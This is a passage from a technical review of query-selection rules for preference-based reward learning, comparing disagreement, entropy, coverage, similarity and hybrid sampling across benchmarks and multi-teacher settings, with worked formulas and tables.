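Whether a pair of clips is informative also depends on the teacher. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so a simulated teacher that looks only at the score has almost nothing to compare. Christiano and colleagues found that their human teachers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and that agents trained on these answers did better than agents trained on the game's own score with the same kind of algorithm.

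Clarke was unsure how far these results would carry over to more complicated tasks, and considered the grid "far from ideal" because its rewards are sparser than a person's preferences.

### A gain on Quadruped

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling on larger tasks, with 1,400 queries and ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy both did better than uniform sampling on Quadruped, but neither made a difference on Walker or on Cheetah, a two-legged runner. With simulated robot arms, disagreement and entropy generally did better than uniform sampling at opening a door, opening a drawer, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, but there was little difference at closing a drawer or opening a window.

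Their explanation is that choosing queries by uncertainty helps on complex tasks and not on simple ones. This resembles Clarke's first property, but they did not measure complexity independently of the results. The query budgets are only a partial guide to complexity. The drawer-opening and sweeping tasks had budgets of up to 50,000 queries, which suggests that their rewards were hard to learn. But the door and button tasks, where the rules generally helped, had the same budgets as the two tasks where they didn't.

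Batch size is also a confound in the locomotion results. The program asked 140 queries per session on Walker and Cheetah, but 70 on Quadruped, the only locomotion task with a gain. It therefore refitted the reward models twice as often on Quadruped for the same number of answers, and Clarke's experiments suggest that smaller batches favour scores of this kind.

The B-Pref experiments mostly remove this worry for Quadruped, because disagreement and entropy sampling still beat uniform sampling with large batches. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 queries in batches of 100 and 2,000 in batches of 200, again with ten runs. It is still unclear whether smaller batches would produce a gain on Walker.

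### Spreading out the batch did not help

B-Pref compared six rules on Quadruped. Besides uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling, they included coverage, which picks queries that are far apart from one another, and two combinations, which first make a shortlist by disagreement or entropy and then spread the batch out within it. (B-Pref calls these combinations "hybrid" sampling, but they say nothing about how similar the two segments within a query should be.)

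Disagreement and entropy, each used alone, did best. Coverage alone did not improve on uniform sampling and took longer to compute. The combinations did worse than the scores they started from.

This is a little surprising, because coverage is meant to prevent repetition within a batch. The distance measure may explain it. The program joins all the states of both segments in a query into one long list of numbers and compares the lists. Two clips of the same gait can be far apart by this measure if one starts half a stride later, so a batch that looks well spread may still repeat a question. Coverage also tends to select unusual clips, such as a robot lying on its back, that the agent may never produce again. Lee and colleagues did not test either explanation. They acknowledge that the distance between two queries also changes if the segments in one of them swap places, but they expect this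 to matter little in practice. The result is therefore evidence against this version of coverage on one task, and a better distance measure might change it.

### More ties and higher returns

B-Pref tested the sampling rules on Quadruped with 2,000 queries and an indifferent teacher, which can declare a pair tied. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other rules, and so fewer answers that named a winner, but they still led to higher returns.

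Lee and colleagues' explanation is that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information. A pair can do this even if the answer is a tie. If three reward models predict 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, a tie contradicts two of them, and training pulls both towards 0.5.

The higher returns may also cause some of the extra ties. The teacher's threshold for a tie rises with the agent's average return, so more pairs count as ties as the agent improves. A rule that trains a better agent could therefore receive more ties even if it were no more likely to pick close pairs. Separating the two effects would require holding the threshold fixed or giving both rules the same pool of clips.

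### Gains from ten queries on fixed datasets

Shin and colleagues worked with fixed datasets, so their choice of queries could not change the pool of candidates. Their five main tasks were two mazes where a ball has to reach a target, a two-legged runner called Halfcheetah, a traffic simulation called Flow Merge, and a robot arm in a kitchen.

The table gives average scores over three runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. The last column, calculated from the control experiments, gives the score of the better of two agents trained on a constant reward, which contains no information about the task.

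| Task | Uniform | Disagreement, ensemble | Disagreement, dropout | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 13 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 | −11 |
| Halfcheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 | 80 |
| Flow Merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 | −73 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 | about 100 |

In Shin and colleagues' results, random queries beat ensemble disagreement by 21 points on Flow Merge, although their discussion says disagreement won on all five tasks. The Kitchen result means little, because an agent trained on a constant reward does about as well there as one trained on the true reward, and Halfcheetah is not much better as a test. That leaves a gain of about 15 points on each maze and the loss on Flow Merge, which is weak evidence with three runs per task. Disagreement also scored higher on 10 of 11 further datasets, but Shin and colleagues had set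 these aside because training on a constant reward worked nearly as well as training on the true one.

The gains in the mazes came early. The small maze was scored after 10 queries (5 random, then 5 selected) and the medium maze after 15. If uncertainty estimates were useless before about 50 answers, as Clarke suspected, selection should not have helped.

Two differences from CartPole may explain this. The recorded ball had already travelled to random destinations all over the maze, so the program never had to wait for the agent to discover anything. The task was also only to locate a target, which a few well-chosen comparisons can do. The number of answers a task needs is therefore not a reliable guide on its own, and a threshold of 50 does not apply everywhere.

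The dropout column shows results for the same disagreement score, with uncertainty estimated by dropout instead of an ensemble. This version did worse than uniform sampling on four of the five tasks. On the medium maze, switching to dropout turned a gain of 15 points into a loss of 19. The same switch made no significant difference in Clarke's CartPole experiments, but the source of the uncertainty estimates can matter a great deal on a task where selection has an effect.

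The ensemble's advantage also appeared with human teachers. In the small user study, ensemble disagreement sampling had the highest return of the methods compared on the medium maze, at 122.6. An agent trained on the true reward reached 134.6.

### The length of a clip can matter more than the choice of clip

In a more recent test, the choice of queries had little effect. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for several teachers with different goals, such as making a simulated robot run fast or save energy. It learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains a set of policies that balance the rewards in different ways.

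Their method uses uniform sampling by default. Switching to entropy sampling gave only a modest gain, and segment length mattered more than the choice of queries. They did not test disagreement sampling, which requires an ensemble, and their standard version has a single reward model per teacher.

We would expect a roughly modest gain from Clarke's first property. On their version of Cheetah, the default budget was 3,900 queries per teacher, but 260 were enough to learn adequate policies. With 15 times as many answers as it needs for a reasonable result, a reward model can probably still learn well when many of them are uninformative. According to the published pseudocode, the method also draws its queries from clips that the agent recorded during its initial exploration, so entropy sampling cannot find informative behaviour that appears only later in training.

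The effect of segment length agrees with earlier results. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned more from comparisons of longer segments than from comparisons of single steps, probably because longer segments gave the reward model more context. Christiano and colleagues also saw large differences between single frames and clips on their robot tasks, where longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

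Longer clips also take a human teacher longer to judge. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in a short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and Christiano's team chose the shortest length at which this began. Simulated teachers answer instantly whatever the length, so experiments with them tend to understate the human time that long clips require. Even so, anyone with a fixed amount of human time should probably choose the clip length before the sampling rule.

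### What the tasks with a gain have in common

The obvious candidates for a dividing line are the total number of queries and the number the program asks before it refits the reward models. Neither works:

| Task | Queries | Queries per refit | Runs | Compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (Clarke) | about 30 | 1 | 20 | No significant difference |
| Small and medium maze (Shin and colleagues) | 10 and 15 | 1 | 3 | About 15 points higher |
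| Walker and Cheetah (PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues) | 1,400 | 140 | 10 | No gain |
| Quadruped (PEBBLE) | 1,400 | 70 | 10 | Higher returns |
| Quadruped (B-Pref, Lee and colleagues) | 1,000 or 2,000 | 100 or 200 | 10 | Higher returns |

Gains over random choice appear with both 10 and 2,000 queries, and with batch sizes of both 1 and 200. Small batches may well help a selection score that already works on a task, but they did not produce a gain on CartPole.

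Clarke's second property fits the evidence better. Disagreement sampling seems to help when the candidate pool contains a small share of pairs that are worth much more than the rest. The grid with lava is the clearest case, because we know how rare the valuable clips were there. The mazes plausibly fit too, since the recorded clips cover the whole maze and some must reveal much more about the target than others. On CartPole, almost any set of 30 pairs seems good enough.

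For the robots, this explanation is still a guess. Quadruped has more joints to coordinate than Walker, so there may be more ways for the reward model to be wrong, and a random pair may be less likely to expose any particular error. But none of these experiments measured how much the value of an answer varies from pair to pair on either task. With a simulated teacher, it would be fairly easy to refit the reward model with each answer from a pool of candidate pairs in turn and record how much its predictions improve. If a few pairs account for most of the improvement on Quadruped and all pairs are about equally useful on Walker, the explanation is probably right.

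Without such a measurement, the best guide for a new task is how well uniform sampling does. If an agent trained on random queries already comes close to one trained on the true reward, a better rule can only save some queries. If it falls far short, disagreement sampling is worth trying, provided that the agent sometimes produces the behaviour the teacher wants and that the uncertainty comes from an ensemble. This advice has limits, since on Flow Merge uniform sampling beat the true reward and disagreement sampling did worse.

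## Similarity sampling: asking about pairs within one teacher's competence

Disagreement sampling selects pairs without checking whether anyone can judge them. This matters more with several teachers, because a pair that is easy for one may be too hard for another. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), a workshop paper, proposed similarity sampling to address this. It picks pairs of similar segments, on the theory that one teacher is then likely to know about both.

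Their real-world example is a text summary project in which some people trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others trained on CNN articles. Each group knows its own material, but neither is well placed to compare a Reddit summary with a CNN one. Standard methods treat all the answers as if they came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three well-known language model projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely about values rather than skill. The expertise problem leaves values aside by assuming that all the teachers share one true reward function and differ only in how reliably they report it.

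### Reliability that depends on the query

The simulated teachers in B-Pref have a single constant β, as the settings in Lee and colleagues' code show. Daniels-Koch and Freedman keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace the constant with a function of the two segments. Each teacher has their own β-function, which peaks at a centre $c$ and falls off around it:

$$\beta(A,B) = a\,\exp\left(-\lVert b\,([g(A),g(B)]-c)\rVert^2\right)$$

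The feature map $g$ turns a segment into one or more numbers, and $[g(A),g(B)]$ puts the numbers for both segments into one list. The constant $a$ is the highest β the teacher reaches, which is 1 in the experiments. The constant $b$ determines how fast β falls. (The paper calls $b$ a width, but a larger $b$ makes the region of competence narrower.)

The minus sign corrects the formula printed in the paper, which has none. Without the sign, β would be 1 at the centre and grow without limit as distance from the centre increased, so every teacher would be worst in their own speciality. The paper also calls the function a Gaussian kernel and describes queries on which every teacher has a low β, and both require the minus sign. The paper links to its code, where anyone reproducing the experiments can check the sign.

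Daniels-Koch and Freedman spaced the centres evenly over the range of $g$. To set $b$, they paired each segment with a copy of itself, took the β of the best teacher for that pair, and found the lowest such β over all segments. They chose $b$ so that an agent whose teacher always had this lowest β would still reach nearly optimal performance. So in this model, every segment has a teacher who can judge it well enough, as long as the other segment in the query is similar.

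### Why a distant pair has no good teacher

Suppose the only feature is walking speed, on a scale from 0 to 8, and four teachers have their centres at speeds 1, 3, 5 and 7, with $b = 1/2$. Each query is then a point in a square, with the speed of segment A along one side and the speed of segment B along the other. The four centres lie on the diagonal where the speeds are equal, at (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5) and (7, 7), and β falls in every direction from each of them. Pairs with very different speeds lie in the two corners far from the diagonal, where there are no centres.

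The last column below gives the chance that the best available teacher answers correctly, with the reward difference fixed at 2 for every pair to isolate the effect of β.

| Speeds of A and B | Centre of the best teacher | That teacher's β | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 85% |
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 0.61 | 77% |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 1 and 7 | 3 or 5 | 0.007 | 50% |

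A little algebra shows why no choice of teacher rescues the last pair. Write $m$ for the teacher's centre, $\bar{g}$ for the average of the two speeds and $d$ for the difference between them. Then

$$\beta = \exp\left(-2b^2(\bar{g}-m)^2\right)\cdot\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}b^2d^2\right)$$

The first factor depends on how close the pair as a whole is to the teacher's speciality, so asking a better-suited teacher raises it. The second depends only on the distance between the segments and is the same for every teacher. For speeds 1 and 7, the second factor is 0.011, so even a teacher with a centre at exactly 4 would be close to guessing. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call a query inter-domain when every teacher has a low β for it, but they don't specify a threshold.

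Oddly, the model gives the specialists in speeds 3 and 7 a β of only 0.02 each for comparing those two speeds, while the teacher at 5, who specialises in neither, has 0.14. People may not work this way. Someone who knows walking well can often tell that a clip of unfamiliar running has gone badly wrong, and some people know both gaits well. Daniels-Koch and Freedman defined the β-functions by hand and left tests with real specialists to future work.

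### The rule and its feature map

Similarity sampling picks the pairs from the stored experience $\mathcal{D}$ that minimise the distance between the two segments' features:

$$\min_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{D}}\lVert g(A)-g(B)\rVert$$

This brings the second factor of β as close to 1 as the pool allows. The first factor depends on which teacher is asked, and whenever Daniels-Koch and Freedman compared query rules, the program sent each query to the teacher with the highest β for it. They call this max-β selection and acknowledge that it is impossible with real people, whose β-functions are unknown. Similarity sampling is interesting because it needs only $g$. A program with access to the β-functions would not need it, since it could discard every query on which the best β is too low.

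The experiments measure the distance between segments with the same map that defines the teachers' specialities, so the rule compares segments on exactly the features that matter for expertise. With human teachers, the designer has to guess those features. If the designer picks speed but the teachers really differ in which terrain they know, two clips at the same speed on sand and on ice count as similar, even though no teacher can compare them. If the designer adds a dozen irrelevant features to be safe, differences in those features can dominate the distance, and the rule will discard many pairs that a teacher could have judged. The paper's description of its experiments does not name the features used on either task, so it is hard to tell how much the choice favoured the rule.

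The relation between $g$ and the reward matters just as much. Suppose the reward is for speed and the teachers specialise by terrain. Two clips on the same terrain can differ widely in speed, so the rule can keep terrain fixed and still select informative pairs. If the teachers specialise by speed instead, a pair that is close in $g$ is also close in reward, so it provides very little information about the reward.

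### How little a close pair can teach

The simplest case has one feature and a linear reward, $R = wx$, where the true weight $w$ is 1 and the program has to estimate it. If the feature differs by Δ between the two segments, the teacher prefers A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta w\Delta})$. The slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to $w$ is $\beta\Delta(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose A and 0 otherwise. Its average is zero, and its variance is

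$$I = \beta^2\Delta^2\,p(1-p)$$

This is the Fisher information of one label, the standard measure of how precisely an observation lets us estimate a parameter. After $n$ labels, the estimate of $w$ has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. Liu and colleagues give the version for many features, without β, and conclude that a comparison is informative if the features differ a lot and the answer is still somewhat uncertain.

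For a teacher with β = 1:

| Difference Δ | Probability that the teacher picks the better segment | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.089 | 1,100 |

The information peaks near Δ = 2.4. Beyond that, the teacher's answer is nearly certain in advance. For small differences, $p$ is close to one half and the information is about $\beta^2\Delta^2/4$, so halving the distance between the segments divides the information by four. The similarity rule sets no minimum distance, so it can select pairs that provide almost no information. A larger pool of candidates makes this problem worse because it contains pairs that are even more alike.

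Similarity sampling gave an early gain on one of Daniels-Koch and Freedman's two tasks, but the gain later faded. They write that it may have faded because of a bias toward uninformative queries. The formula predicts such a bias if $g$ tracks the reward. Confirming that the bias was the cause would require knowing the reward differences in the pairs that the program selected.

### When closeness pays

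If the teacher's reliability falls with distance, β might be 1 for a close pair with Δ = 0.5 and only 0.1 for a distant pair with Δ = 2.4. The close pair would then provide 0.059 units of information, as in the table, and the distant pair about 0.014, or about a quarter as much. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how β falls with distance for human teachers.

β and Δ enter the formula only through their product, and a larger product means more information as long as βΔ is below about 2.4. Within that range, a close pair is better only if moving the segments together raises the teacher's reliability β by a larger factor than it shrinks the difference Δ. In the example, Δ shrinks by a factor of 4.8 and β grows by a factor of 10. The distant pair would be the better query if its β were above 0.21 instead of 0.1.

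A query with a low β can still get a reliable answer if the two segments' rewards differ enough. With β = 0.1, a teacher is right 56% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.4 and 95% of the time when they differ by 30. A difference of 30 is possible on Walker, where a 50-step segment from a good agent can earn more than 40.

The Gaussian kernel lets us calculate the best distance. For a pair centred on a teacher's speciality, with $b = 1/2$ as before and a reward equal to the speed, the product βΔ is $\Delta e^{-\Delta^2/8}$. This is largest at Δ = 2 (in general at $1/b$), where β is 0.61 and the information in a label is 0.26. The information falls to 0.0025 at Δ = 0.1 and to 0.001 at Δ = 6. So if the model is right and the reward follows the same feature, the best pair is moderately far apart, and a rule that minimises distance picks pairs that are much too close. Suppose speeds are spread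 evenly over the scale and the program keeps the closest tenth of its candidate pairs. Those pairs are at most about 0.4 apart, and their labels carry about 0.01 on average. Randomly chosen pairs, many of them inter-domain, would average about 0.1. It would make more sense to cap the distance than to minimise it.

This comparison favors random pairs in one respect, because the formula assumes that the program has the correct β for every answer and gives unreliable answers little weight. An ordinary reward model assumes β = 1 for every answer. If teachers choose the better segment of the distant pair only 56% of the time, the model estimates a reward difference of 0.24, when the true difference is 2.4. When trained on equal numbers of the close and distant pairs from the example, its estimate of $w$ settles near 0.14 instead of 1.

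This does little harm when there is only one feature, since an agent still learns that more is better. When there are several, it distorts the trade-offs between them by giving too little weight to features that vary mostly across teachers' specialities, compared with features that vary within one. More labels of the same kind will not correct this distortion, so it is a better argument for avoiding inter-domain queries than the information count.

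### Choosing the teacher as well as the pair

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the most reliable teacher is often not the best one to ask, contrary to the assumption behind max-β selection. In the paper's setting, each teacher has a single known β and the pair comes up at random. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward. It asks the teacher whose answer would, on average, leave the updated distribution closest to the true weights.

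The test used simulated restaurant recommendations with three features (cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant is vegan-friendly) and 21 teachers with β values from 0 to 4. Over 100 queries, repeated with 100 different true rewards, the method clearly beat always asking the most rational teacher, asking a random one, and always asking one with β = 1. It began with highly rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as it became more confident.

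The reason is that mistakes reveal the size of a difference. The program can estimate how close two restaurants are from how often a teacher picks the worse one, but a teacher who never does so shows only which is better. The formula for $I$ agrees. For a reward difference of 6, $I$ is 0.44 per label for a teacher with β = 0.4, 0.089 for one with β = 1, and practically zero for one with β = 4. The formula applies once the program has a good estimate. Early on, when it doesn't yet know which restaurant is better, a highly rational teacher is more useful, which fits the order in which the program chose its teachers. The size of the effect is also partly due to the task, where rewards could easily differ by tens of units and a fairly low β was enough for reliable answers.

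Max-β selection is less of a problem for similarity sampling. In the 2022 model β never exceeds 1, so when the reward difference is below 2.4, the most reliable teacher is also the most informative. Less rational teachers are also useful only if their β is known, because a reward model that assumes β = 1 will misinterpret their mistakes.

Freedman and colleagues also criticise max-β selection for ignoring what a teacher costs, and they add the question of when to ask at all. In their hidden utility bandit, the program chooses at every step between pulling one of several arms and paying a teacher to compare two items. Each arm produces items with fixed probabilities, and the program earns the value of the item it gets without seeing that value. Their method, active teacher selection, keeps a probability distribution over the item values and the arms, and simulates possible futures several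 steps ahead. It asks a question only if the answer is likely to improve later choices by more than the question costs.

In the main experiment, the program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which types of paper are more relevant. Over 20 such tasks with 25 runs each, active teacher selection earned the most reward and estimated the values most accurately. But the simpler methods it was compared with were at a disadvantage, because they explored at random for 50 to 200 steps and then estimated the values from the middle professor's answers. With a β of 0.01, that professor is right only 52% of the time even when the values are as far apart as 8 and 1. The fairer comparison is between two versions of active teacher selection. The version that chose its professor did much better than the one given a random professor, which usually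 failed to find the best conference.

The method needs a β for each teacher, which can be estimated by having all the teachers answer the same query many times. If a teacher picks the worse item with frequency $P$, then $\ln(1/P-1)$ equals that teacher's β times the difference in value between the two items. That difference is the same for every teacher, so the results give the teachers' relative rationality. A teacher who errs 10% of the time scores 2.2 and one who errs 30% of the time scores 0.85, which makes the first about 2.6 times as rational. In simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell an expert from someone who is guessing, but not to rank teachers of similar skill.

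Neither of these methods addresses the expertise problem as Daniels-Koch and Freedman posed it. Both give each teacher one β for all queries, so neither has inter-domain queries, and both draw the pairs at random to isolate the choice of teacher. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method closer to the original problem. It lets reliability vary with the type of conversation, and it chooses the conversation and the annotator together, picking the combination that most increases the determinant of the total Fisher information. With a single feature, this means picking the largest $I$, so closeness and a high β matter only through their effect on $I$.

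Such a method still has to learn where each teacher is reliable. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) does this for experts who advise a decision-maker, by dividing problems into regions where the experts' competence differs. In preference-based reinforcement learning, Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how a teacher's answers vary across similar queries, or training a network to predict it alongside the reward model. They report that their first attempts suggest this is hard. One obstacle is the number of answers needed. Estimating β for four teachers in ten regions, with 50 repeated questions per teacher in each region, would take 2,000 answers, which is the total B-Pref allows for its largest locomotion runs.

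## Hybrid sampling: combining two scores

Similarity sampling avoids pairs that no teacher can judge, but it often selects pairs whose answers provide little information. Disagreement sampling selects pairs whose answers would be informative, regardless of whether any teacher can judge them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman proposed a hybrid of the two, mainly to correct similarity sampling's bias towards uninformative pairs.

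### Disagreement minus distance

The hybrid rule fills a feedback session in four steps:

1. Take a batch of candidate pairs from the stored experience.
2. For each pair, compute the ensemble's disagreement $D$ and the distance $d = \lVert g(A)-g(B)\rVert$ between the two segments' features.
3. Normalise both numbers across the batch.
4. Subtract the normalised distance from the normalised disagreement, and send the pairs with the highest results to the teacher.

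Step 3 is necessary because the two scores have different scales. With three reward models, the variance cannot exceed 0.22, while the distance between two segments can reach 8 if speed ranges from 0 to 8. Without normalisation, distance would almost entirely determine which pairs are selected.

One common way to normalise is min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value in the batch to 0 and the largest to 1. The score of a pair is then

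$$\frac{D-D_{\min}}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}-\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

Here is a batch of four pairs whose scores are already on this scale:

| Pair | Disagreement | Distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, far apart | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Nearly identical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Contested, close together | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mostly settled, far apart | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

If the teacher has time for only one query, disagreement sampling picks the contested pair that is far apart, and similarity sampling picks the nearly identical pair. Hybrid sampling picks the contested pair that is close together. Compared with disagreement sampling's choice, this pair has 0.3 less disagreement, but its distance is 0.7 smaller.

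The paper's wording can mislead anyone implementing the rule. It says to subtract the "similarity scores" from the disagreement scores and maximise the result, but its similarity score is a distance, which is small for similar segments. A program whose score rises with similarity has to add the two scores instead.

### How the rule can find a middle distance

In the one-feature example for similarity sampling, the most informative pairs were moderately far apart. The hybrid rule can find such pairs because disagreement falls to zero as two segments become identical. Suppose the reward is proportional to speed, speeds range from 0 to 8, and three reward models have learned weights of 0, 1 and 2. For two segments whose speeds differ by Δ, the models' predicted probabilities that the teacher prefers the faster one are 0.5, $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ and $1/(1+e^{-2\Delta})$.

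| Speed difference | Variance | Normalised variance | Normalised distance | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 1/16 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.44 | 1/8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.78 | 1/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.97 | 1/2 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.056 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Disagreement sampling would pick a difference of 8, similarity sampling would pick 0, and the hybrid score peaks at about 2.5. For the specialists in the earlier example ($b = 1/2$), a label was most informative at a difference of 2, so the hybrid rule comes close to the best choice.

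That is partly luck, because the rule depends on the range of distances in the batch but not on how quickly the teachers' competence falls off. If each teacher's speciality were half as wide ($b = 1$), the best difference would be 1, but the hybrid score would still peak at 2.5, where even a teacher whose speciality is centred on the pair has a β of only 0.04.

In work on language models, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) similarly argue in *Reviving The Classics* that a good set of comparisons should balance exploring the space of responses with choosing pairs that have moderate reward differences.

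The two scores don't conflict when the reward models disagree about something that $g$ doesn't measure, as in the earlier example of teachers who specialise by terrain.

### Normalisation and outliers

Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that they normalise both scores but give no formula, so anyone reproducing the rule has to take the normalisation method from their released code. The choice of method can change which pairs the program selects.

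Suppose the batch of four gains a fifth pair with a disagreement of 0.5 and a distance of 10, ten times the previous maximum. Such a distance could occur if the simulator threw a robot across the room. With this pair in the batch, min-max scaling divides every other distance by ten. The contested pair that is far apart scores 0.91, the one that is close together scores 0.68, and the hybrid rule makes the same choice as disagreement sampling.

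Another common method, the z-score, subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. It leads to the same switch in a batch of five, but is much more robust in a larger batch. If 1,000 pairs have distances spread like those of the original four, adding one such outlier shrinks the differences between the other scaled distances by about 18% with z-scores, but by 90% with min-max scaling.

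Replacing each value with its rank removes the influence of outliers but discards the size of the differences, so the two contested pairs in the original batch would tie. A simple compromise is to cap extreme distances, for example at the 95th percentile, before scaling.

### Equal weights and the case for changing them

The rule subtracts one normalised score from the other, so it gives both a weight of 1. This choice matters little in the worked batch. If we multiply the distance by any weight $w$ between 0.43 and 3.5, the rule still selects the contested pair whose trajectories are close together.

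Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking. Suppose the three models' predictions for each pair are independent draws from a bell curve. Among 1,000 pairs, the largest variance is typically about 7.5 times the average, so min-max scaling puts most disagreement scores close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If speeds are spread evenly over their range, the normalised distances have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Distance then affects the ranking of a typical pair almost twice as much as disagreement does.

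Subtraction also lets a small distance make up for a lack of information. A pair with disagreement 0.1 and distance 0 scores 0.10, while one with disagreement 0.6 and distance 0.55 scores only 0.05. Multiplying the disagreement by 1 minus the distance would give the two pairs 0.10 and 0.27. A product seems more natural because an answer is useful only if the models are uncertain and the teacher is reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report results only for subtraction.

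The weight on distance could change during training. Early on, the ensemble's disagreement mostly reflects its random initialization, while the distance needs no training, which is a reason to weight distance heavily at first and less later. On the other hand, the first few answers mainly have to establish which direction is better, and a pair with an obvious winner does that well even if the teacher is not very reliable. This is a reason for the opposite schedule. Nobody seems to have compared the two schedules for this rule.

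Normalising each batch separately already changes the effective weights. If the largest variance in a batch is 0.1 early in training and 0.001 later, min-max scaling turns both into 1, so the rule treats almost settled questions as highly contested. Distances have the same problem. Once the agent has settled on one gait, a specialist in that gait can probably judge every recent pair, but the rule still penalises pairs that are slightly further apart than the rest. Fixed units for both scores would avoid this, but someone would have to choose them.

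### Other rules called hybrid

The 2022 rule scores each pair on its own, so it can fill a batch with near-copies of one question. Other hybrid rules address that problem and ignore the distance between the two segments of a query. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uncertainty, relevance to the current policy, ease of answering, diversity within a batch and cost as separate criteria for choosing queries, and a "hybrid" could combine any of them. Two such combinations are the hybrid rule in B-Pref and DUO, a method by Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025). Both start from uncertainty, as the 2022 rule does, but combine it with different criteria:

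| Rule | Distance within a query | Distance between queries | Current behaviour | How the criteria combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 hybrid | Small | Ignored | Ignored | Subtraction |
| B-Pref hybrid | Ignored | Large, measured in states | Ignored | A shortlist, then coverage |
| DUO | Ignored | Large, measured in predicted rewards | Preferred | Three filters in a row |

The distance between the two segments in a query is independent of the distance between queries. On the speed scale, the queries (1, 1.2), (4, 4.2) and (7, 7.2) each compare similar segments but are far from one another. The queries (1, 7) and (1.2, 7.1) are nearly the same, though each compares very different segments. A program could therefore use the 2022 rule to make a shortlist and then apply coverage to spread out the batch.

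### Coverage as an algorithm

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues choose a batch so that every candidate query has a chosen query near it. More precisely, they want to minimise the largest distance between any candidate and the nearest chosen query. Finding the best batch takes too long for large pools, so they choose greedily. The standard greedy algorithm for this goal works as follows:

1. Represent each candidate query by the joined states of its two segments (100 states for 50-step segments).
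2. Choose a starting query.
3. For every remaining query, find the distance to the nearest query already chosen.
4. Add the query for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.

Suppose five queries lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the batch size is three. Starting from 0, the algorithm adds 10, then 2. The two queries left out, 1 and 9, are each 1 away from a chosen query. In general, the largest distance from any query to its nearest chosen query is at most twice the smallest that any batch of the same size could achieve. But because the algorithm always takes the most distant candidate, it strongly favors outliers. With another query at 50, it would choose that one immediately after 0, even if the clip showed a simulator fault.

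The B-Pref hybrid runs the same algorithm on a shortlist of the queries with the highest disagreement or entropy. It never adds the two criteria together, so it needs no normalisation. The length of the shortlist, rather than a weight, sets the balance between them. With 1,000 candidates and a batch of 100, a shortlist of 100 gives pure disagreement sampling and a shortlist of 1,000 gives pure coverage.

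In the earlier comparison on Quadruped, both versions did worse than disagreement or entropy alone. Repeating that test may take extra work, because the instructions Lee and colleagues published with their code cover only uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling.

### DUO: three sources of waste

DUO stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy". Feng and colleagues trace wasted queries to three weaknesses in earlier methods:

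- **Irrelevant clips.** Most methods draw clips from the whole history of training, including behaviour that the current policy would almost never produce. Policy updates depend on the rewards of what the agent does now, so Feng and colleagues argue that correcting the reward elsewhere doesn't help with the next update.
- **Close calls.** Entropy sampling also selects toss-ups, which are tiring for a person to judge.
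- **Repetition.** Many methods fill a batch without checking whether its queries resemble one another.

DUO applies one filter for each problem, in that order. Apart from the choice of queries, it follows PEBBLE and normally uses an ensemble of three reward models.

### Finding behaviour that is still current

The program could collect fresh trajectories with the current policy before every session, but that would take many extra steps in the environment. DUO instead searches the replay buffer for stored trajectories that the current policy $\pi$ would be likely to produce. It scores a trajectory $\tau$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ by the log-probability of its actions:

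$$O(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The program then converts the scores to z-scores, replaces negative ones with 0, and draws trajectories with probability proportional to the result. If five trajectories score 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, their z-scores are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The program draws the trajectory that scored 500 two thirds of the time and the one that scored 400 a third of the time. It never draws the other three.

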